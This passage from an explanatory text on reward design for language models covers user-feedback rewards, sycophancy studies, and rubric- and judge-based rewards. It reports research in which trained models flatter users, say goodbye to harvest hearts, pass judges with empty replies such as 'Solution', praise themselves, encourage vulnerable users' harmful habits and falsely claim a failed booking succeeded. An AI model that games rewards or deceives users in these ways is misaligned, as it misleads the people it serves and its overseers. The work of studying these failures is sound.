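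The simulated conversations became longer, averaging 4.48 turns compared with 3.40 for the earlier version and 2.68 for the supervised model. This is weak evidence of better conversation, because a conversation counted as finished when a speaker gave one of eight dull replies or largely repeated itself, and the reward had trained the model to avoid almost exactly these two things.

The human evaluation is more informative. Three judges compared each pair of outputs from the new model and the earlier version:

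| Question | New model better | Earlier version better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The reward clearly made replies easier to answer, but it did not significantly improve the quality of single replies. The large advantage in the last row comes from conversations between two copies of the same model. The new model gets stuck less often when talking to itself, but a person might have kept a conversation with the earlier version going.

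Li and colleagues also found weaknesses that could be expected from the formulas. The model tended to end its messages with a question and sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic. Because the second term compares only consecutive messages, the two copies could also repeat longer loops, asking each other's name and age again and again. The researchers concluded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from people would be better.

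### Rewards calculated from conversation logs

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for dialogue rewards in how people had responded to chat models. They put more than 40 models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and model replies. Because they calculated the rewards afterwards, they could test many signals on the same conversations.

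The main reward combined seven signals with nearly equal weights, from 0.12 for conversation length to 0.16 for questions. The researchers also trained a model on each signal alone. The last column of the table gives each model's total human rating on five seven-point scales, out of a maximum of 35, with margins of error between 1.4 and 1.9 points.

| Signal | Calculation | Unwanted reply that could raise it | Rating |
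|---|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | Weighted sum of the emojis that a classifier predicts for the user's message | Flattery, or agreement with a false statement | 15.4 |
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word in the model's reply and 0.5 for a question mark | A meaningless question | 14.7 |
| Words typed | Number of words in the user's response | A confusing remark that the user has to correct | 13.7 |
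| Change in sentiment | Whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one | An insult followed by an apology | 13.6 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies | A reply that withholds what the user asked for | 13.6 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's response | Nonsense that the user finds funny | 13.0 |
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the reply | A repetition of the user's message | 12.4 |

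Small details of these calculations matter. A program that counts every "ha" as laughter would count a puzzled "what?" too. Jaques and colleagues report that laughter was extremely rare, so their program probably didn't make this mistake. The length reward gives the most credit to replies near the end of a long conversation, even though one of them may have made the user leave.

Learning from a fixed log also makes it hard to correct overestimated rewards. The researchers used *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward for each possible next token and favours the token with the highest estimate. The vocabulary had 20,000 tokens, and the log contained few examples of most of them in any given context, so some estimates were much too high by chance. A system that learns only from a log can't discover these errors by trying the tokens in conversations with users.

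The most effective remedy was a KL penalty. The training objective was the reward divided by 2, minus the divergence from a model trained on ordinary conversations, equivalent to β = 2 in the earlier notation. The researchers also made five estimates of each future reward, each with different random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest. This makes the policy less likely to choose responses for which the estimates disagree.

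Ninety paid workers then tested the new models in live conversations. Without the KL penalty, the basic model asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." Its total rating was 11.9, while models with the penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7. Those models wrote more natural text and became more polite, cheerful and supportive.

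Among the models trained on a single signal, the one rewarded for user sentiment got the best rating, although its lead over the one rewarded for asking questions is well within the margins of error. A model can earn the question reward without any cooperation from the user, but the penalty helped enough that this reward produced the most fluent model in the table. The model rewarded for making users type more did not get the most words out of them, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of data.

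Overall, the trained models drew more positive responses than the original model, as measured by the signals, but people did not rate them higher. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the signals leave out part of what makes a conversation good. In support of this, one method got users to type the most words but received lower quality ratings than another.

The website also let users vote each reply up or down. Training on those votes gave a total rating of only 13.0, because people seldom voted even though the instructions asked them to. Jaques and colleagues concluded that signals such as sentiment are a more scalable way to learn what people prefer. But the study had so few conversations and votes that the result is weak evidence about how useful votes would be to a service with millions of users.

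## Dialogue rewards taken from users' ratings

A company with millions of users can collect far more ratings than Jaques and colleagues could. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on user signals such as the thumbs-up.

### From a heart reaction to a reward

Training on users' ratings, like training on annotators' choices, first requires a reward model that predicts the ratings new responses would get. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one for the Meta AI chatbot. They wanted a signal that was frequent enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To choose the signal, they compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether they were still active in the second week.

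The researchers chose the heart. When the share of responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher. The same difference in share went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

This is weak evidence that hearts are a good proxy for satisfaction. People who enjoy chatbots may give more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the responses are like. Users also give hearts to only about 0.1% of responses, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate.

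The reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a response gets a heart, given the response and up to ten turns of conversation. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples and raised the share with a heart to 10% to provide enough positive examples. This multiplies the classifier's estimated odds of a heart by about 111, but it doesn't change which of two responses scores higher.

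On later conversations, the classifier scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Across ten new versions of the chatbot that had not trained on hearts, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, which users rarely reward.

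The last step is to mix this score with others. The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, also trained on two reward models built from annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). For each prompt, the program drew four responses and trained the policy on the best, with a KL penalty. The researchers tried three weights for the heart reward and tested each policy on at least a million live prompts:

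| Weight of heart reward | Change in hearts, predicted | Change in hearts, live | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The predicted changes are changes in the reward model's average score. They are higher than the live results but within the margins of error of about ±9 percentage points.

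A gain of 28% means 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the retention figures imply that this gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage means little because the score has an arbitrary zero. The difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the untreated policy's response about 56% of the time.

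The policy with the highest weight also exploited the reward. Users often give a heart as they leave, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to receive one. The policy began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message.

The word "bye" explains little of the gain. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising its share from 0.72% to 2.8% should add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues saw no gaming at a weight of 0.1, but that policy also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so the tendency to close conversations was already present at a weight too low for anyone to notice repeated goodbyes.

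They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the scores. That would still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation, but one in reply to a new question should fail the helpfulness condition.

### Four biases in a social chatbot

Another team at Meta decided against using such signals as direct rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, which it measured as *breadth* (how regularly people used the characters) and *depth* (how much they used them when they did). The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between responses.

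The team also trained models to predict several user signals. The models that predicted a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes agreed well with the preference model about which versions were better. The scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 failed with real users, so agreement between the models was not a reliable sign of quality.

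Nie and colleagues found four biases that would make the signal models easy to game:

| Bias | How people rate | What the reward comes to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | They skip an early clarifying question and rate the final answer | Long answers instead of clarifying questions |
| Praise at the end | They give a thumbs-up as they leave, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common | Flattery and farewells |
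| Uneven rating rates | The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Conversations of a kind that people rate highly |
| Mood from earlier turns | Their satisfaction with earlier turns carries over | Any response in a conversation that was already going well |

Delayed feedback and praise at the end of a conversation both bias the choice between two responses to the same message. A question such as "Which city are you flying from?" may be the most useful reply to a vague request, but it rarely gets a thumbs-up. The "bye" responses in the heart experiment are an example of the bias from praise at the end.

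Uneven rating rates and mood have a less direct effect. Suppose that 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 50% in image generation. If the two uses are equally common, a classifier can predict 70% of ratings correctly without reading the response. GRPO compares responses to the same message, so the difference between uses cancels out, but the rest of the score carries little information about which response is better. A policy trained on whole conversations could also raise its reward by steering people towards role-play.

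Han and colleagues had tested whether separate ratings could replace paired comparisons, but their test could not reveal this problem. They took an existing set of paired responses, kept one at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. But unlike real ratings, the random choice made good and bad labels equally likely for every prompt, so a model could not learn to predict the label from the prompt alone.

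Version 12 failed in a live test. Breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, its win rate against the previous version, as measured by one reward model, was 70.7% on prompts from users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the policy to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the win rates on user and internal prompts as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%.

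They cite this failure as one reason for not training directly on user signals, although they attribute it to overfitting to the reward model in general. The four biases are more specific evidence.

The team instead used the thumbs-up and continuation models to help choose examples for supervised training. For each message from real traffic, a model wrote several candidate responses, and the program kept the highest-ranked one if its score passed a threshold. These models can then influence only the choice among a few responses, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards whatever they overrate. The protection is partial, because each new version helps produce the candidates used to train the next, and a small preference for flattery could build up over many rounds.

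### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger part in training GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

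Suppose a flattering response scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 higher on the rating reward. If the rating reward has a weight of 0.2, the frank response scores 0.1 higher overall. At a weight of 0.3, the flattering response scores 0.1 higher. A small change in weight can therefore change which response training reinforces. OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

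OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no evaluation measured it before release. OpenAI relied on the positive figures over the testers' impressions and released the model.

The user trial was a weak check because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a policy trained on their ratings should do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The expert testers were closer to a *held-out evaluator*, a person or system that scores the policy but does not contribute to its training reward.

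The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a second account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, allowing behavioural problems to block a release even when user trials look good, and giving more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

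Neither account says that OpenAI would stop training on ratings. The second describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it "risky" to include any thumbs-up data, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Why ratings favour agreement

Ratings from hired annotators can reward sycophancy too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from human preference data that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more in line with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these features which response people had preferred.

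Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response was preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias towards agreement was modest.

The researchers also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

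The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the sycophantic responses were the best of 4,096 samples and were compared with corrections that contained no detail. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer. Crowd workers also tended to prefer those corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no fact-checking tools and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors suggest that they could not always tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that annotators who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking whether they agree will not remove it.

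Using Claude 2's preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it was used to choose the best of up to 32 responses, a model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the model being trained repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on work that users said they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have been the only cause.

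### How training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward will increase agreement with false claims. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the probability of agreement changes by

Cov( A, e^(r/β) ) / Z(x)

where the covariance is over responses from the reference model. (Their paper writes the penalty coefficient as 1/β.) If p is the reference model's probability of agreeing, this equals

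p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the responses that agree, and m₀ is the average over those that correct the user. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference model is almost certain to correct the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the change is usually small.

When optimisation is weak, only the average rewards matter. Suppose agreement raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. A reward model that fits these choices scores agreement higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^2.4, or about 11. If the reference model agreed with the false claim 20% of the time, the trained policy would agree about 74% of the time.

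With stronger optimisation, a few overrated responses can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an especially persuasive one, has a reward of 3. Agreement then averages only 0.3. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the best policies do so at these rates:

| Policy | Agrees with the false claim |
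|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 17% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 21% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 58% |

Light training reduces sycophancy here and heavier training increases it, so a short trial run could give a misleadingly good result. This pattern may also help explain the mixed results for Claude 2, although Sharma and colleagues did not test this.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. For a single prompt, the required penalty is β log(m₁/m₀), which is 0.86 in the example at β = 0.5, even though agreeing responses already have the lower average reward. The method also needs a way to detect which prompts contain a false claim, because a penalty on every prompt would teach the policy to contradict users who are right.

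The researchers found that reward models often gave agreement higher scores, and that this predicted the direction in which behaviour changed during training. Their penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so it would not remove any that the reference model already had.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, from before any post-training to the public release. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

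Earlier studies had counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends on both how far the user's claim shifts the model and how strongly the model favoured its original answer. For example, a claim that shifts the log odds by 1.5 towards a wrong answer will change the model's answer if the right answer originally led by 1, but not if it led by 2. Post-training tends to increase this lead, so a released model can change its answer less often even though the user's claim shifts it just as far.

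Every base model (the version before post-training) already showed some deference to claims in the prompt. All of them gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, which is often sensible. But when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer, while every post-trained version abandoned it more often than its base model did.

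Two of those versions had been through supervised training only, so a reward for agreement can't fully explain why models abandon their answers when challenged. The example conversations used in supervised training may also teach this behaviour. Results vary between studies, and Yao and colleagues cite one in which smaller base models abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge.

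### Learning which users to manipulate

A policy usually has no information about individual annotators, but a user's messages may show what the user wants to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a policy can use this information. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in rounds on approval from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest policy and trained it further on those with especially positive or negative ratings.

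In one task, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rated the policy highly if it encouraged them. In another, the policy tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Within a few rounds, the policy learned to encourage the habit and to claim that the booking had succeeded. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

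The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first task susceptible. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other users were independent and gave harmful encouragement low ratings. The policy gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and appropriate advice to the others.

Being rare gave susceptible users little protection because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately. How that policy treats a susceptible user therefore doesn't depend on how many other users there are. If the policy can recognise susceptible users from the text, it can adapt to them without losing reward elsewhere. Rarity can slow this learning, but in the experiment the policy learned to adapt even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

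Two countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing in data from safety training did little, even at up to 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the problem, but in the booking task it led to a subtler one. The policy stopped giving false information about the booking and instead discouraged users from taking the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

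Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little or not at all after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. General tests contain few conversations with the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a team would need to check how the model responds to the kinds of users in its own training data.

Williams and colleagues simulated all of the users and their ratings, and acknowledge that one of their four tasks was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a policy can learn from such ratings, but not how many real users would give them. The difference between users and annotators is also not always clear. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the annotators had chatted with the model themselves, so a response that matched the user's views often matched the annotator's own.

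### Approval and longer-term benefit

The case for using users' reactions as rewards is that hired raters may not represent the people who use the system. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and tastes. An annotator can judge whether a joke suits the guidelines but can't know whether the user found it funny. Reactions also cost almost nothing to collect and cover far more situations than a labelling project could.

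These are good reasons to study users' reactions, but developers can do so without making those reactions the reward. A team can use a model that predicts hearts to check whether people will like a new version less, provided that the new version was not trained on the model's scores. Staff can use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations that went wrong. Users' messages are valuable as training prompts even without ratings. When Nie and colleagues used prompts from conversations with the latest version instead of older versions, engagement depth was 10.6% higher.

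Users' ratings are most useful as a reward when users can judge the result immediately, as with tone or humour. They are least reliable for advice, because its consequences come later. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more, but the study also linked these responses to weaker intentions to help others and greater dependence.

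This preference persists when users have alternatives. In a study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

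More flattery does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an ordinary assistant the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), above versions instructed to be sycophantic. An assistant instructed to be objective scored 3.76 and 3.73. The ordinary assistant was already fairly sycophantic, which suggests that people like a moderate amount. A reward based on approval could therefore favour sycophancy that is too subtle for users to complain about.

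Longer-term measures such as retention would correct some of the short-term errors, since a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye should eventually lose users. But Han and colleagues note that retention is harder to predict from a single response. And if sycophancy makes people more dependent on a chatbot, it may also bring them back more often, so rewarding retention would also reward that dependence.

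A more direct measure would be to ask users weeks later whether the advice worked, for example whether they settled the quarrel they described. Few users would answer, and it would be hard to trace their answers to a single response. The answers would probably be more useful for checking a reward than for training.

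## Language-model judges and rubrics as rewards

Another language model may be able to assess whether advice is sound when users can't. A *judge* is a general language model that scores a reply to a prompt using written instructions. Unlike a reward model, it needs no training on human choices, and a developer can change the scoring criteria by editing the instructions.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

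The simplest method is to ask the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and rescale it to between 0 and 1. This takes one call to the judge per reply, but the scores are coarse. If all 16 replies in a GRPO group get an 8, the group contributes nothing to the update. Averaging several scores for each reply gives finer distinctions.

A judge can also pick the better of two replies, with the reward being the share of comparisons that a reply wins. Comparing 16 replies with each other takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each of them with one fixed reply takes 16 calls. DeepSeek-AI avoided these calls during reinforcement learning by using a helpfulness reward model trained on a judge's comparisons.

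A *rubric* divides the judgement into criteria, usually written for a single prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight w that the reply earns:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. Errors to avoid, called pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9, which a reply earns by avoiding the error.

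Suppose a customer asks for a refund because her parcel is late. The company pays refunds from 15 October, and its tracking record shows the parcel at the Leeds depot, with no delivery date. Reply A is "If your parcel hasn't come by 15 October, you can claim a refund on the Orders page." Reply B is "We're so sorry! Your parcel is in Leeds and will be with you tomorrow", followed by the text of reply A.

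| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct date for a refund | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains where to claim it | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the parcel's location | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Apologises for the delay | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes no unfounded promise | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 3.6 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 | 2.7/3.6 = 0.75 |

Reply B scores higher even though it invents a delivery date, because the location and the apology are together worth 1.0 and the false promise subtracts only 0.9. The difference is tiny, but GRPO would magnify it. Any weight above 1.0 for the last criterion would reverse the order.

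The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score. This worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments and avoids setting a weight for each criterion by hand, but the score doesn't show which criteria a reply met.

### Gains from rubrics and checklists

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, used GRPO to train one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Compared with training on 1–10 scores from the same judge, training with rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using the same generic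 criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning to produce answers that it scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is firmer evidence because that benchmark has known answers.

In another experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

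| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from showing the judge what a correct answer contains. The paper describes even its weakest rubric as significantly better than the judge with a reference answer, but the difference in its table is only 0.3 points.

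*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with two trained reward models. The researchers took 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots, and smaller models wrote replies of varying quality to each request. For each request, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also listed the ways a reply could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same large model scored each reply 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check a requirement, such as the presence of a keyword, they averaged its result with the large model's score.

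They used the scores to rank pairs of replies and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the pairs with DPO. The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows specific instructions, and the last two compare its general replies with another model's.

| Source of the ranking | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
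| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist lowered none of these scores, although its gain on IFEval was negligible under the strict scoring used here and 2.3 points under a more lenient version. The Skywork model did better on both general tests.

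The same large model judged replies with and without a checklist, giving 25 scores per reply each time, so the criteria themselves made a difference. In one example, the model without the checklist gave full marks to both a correct Spanish translation and a line of gibberish, but with the checklist it gave the translation 95 and the gibberish 0.

### Biases that training can exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that language-model judges favour long replies, flattery and replies that claim to be good.

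The order of the replies can also affect pairwise comparisons. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time. If the judge compares every reply in a GRPO group with the same fixed reply, and the group's reply always comes first, they all benefit about equally and the effect mostly cancels. If the judge compares the replies in a group with each other, the order adds noise to the rewards unless each pair appears in both orders.

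A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Training would then pull the policy towards the judge's style, and a second judge from the same family of models might not penalise it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), both by Scale AI researchers, reduce this risk by evaluating with models from other families. The effects of order and self-preference on a trained policy are less well documented than those of wording and tone.

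Wang and colleagues studied wording and tone by adding known biases to a judge. They gave a reply an extra 0.5 points if it had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or praise for itself. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each of the four features with two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the policy found the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The table shows the policies' scores after training on tests close to their training tasks:

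| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

On the instruction data, the policy began to exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 116, the format bonus at step 301 and the self-praise bonus at step 478. A short trial run would therefore have missed the bias that eventually did the most damage. Features that were already more common in good replies tended to emerge sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good replies.

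A general benchmark could also fail to detect the self-praise. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge, the self-praising policy from the instruction data scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

### High marks for empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a cruder fault in a judge when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge received a question, the correct answer and the policy's reply, and had to decide whether the reply matched the answer. The policy learned to write replies of fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

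The researchers then tested ten empty replies, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often judges accepted them:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
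| Qwen2.5 (7B), also trained on truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On school mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, used as a judge, marked the single word "Solution" as correct 90.5% of the time. A policy that solved less than 90.5% of the problems would get more reward by answering only with that word.

The last row shows the results of the researchers' fix. They took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these truncated answers as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Ordinary training had already removed most of the problem, as the row above shows, but adding the truncated answers cut the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. The resulting judge still agreed closely with human graders.

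Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the large Qwen model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the small one. Voting can't correct a judge that is usually wrong. If the verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts an empty reply about 6% of the time when the judge accepts it 20% of the time, and about 99% of the time when the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

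Removing the question from the judge's input, so that it compared only the reply and the correct answer, helped much more in mathematics than on general reasoning questions. The large Qwen model's average fell from 87.6% to zero on the school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answer.

Training a judge to reason may work better than prompting it to. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges trained to reason before scoring with small judges trained to score immediately. Policies trained with either kind of judge eventually earned very high rewards. When a much larger held-out judge evaluated the policies, the scores of those trained with immediate-scoring judges fell to a very low level. The scores of those trained with reasoning judges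 also fell, but by less and from a higher peak.

### Credit for criteria that a reply does not meet

With rubrics, the damage is harder to see because the replies look complete. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's replies to a separate set of difficult HealthBench prompts. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so using it to grade every training sample would have been expensive.

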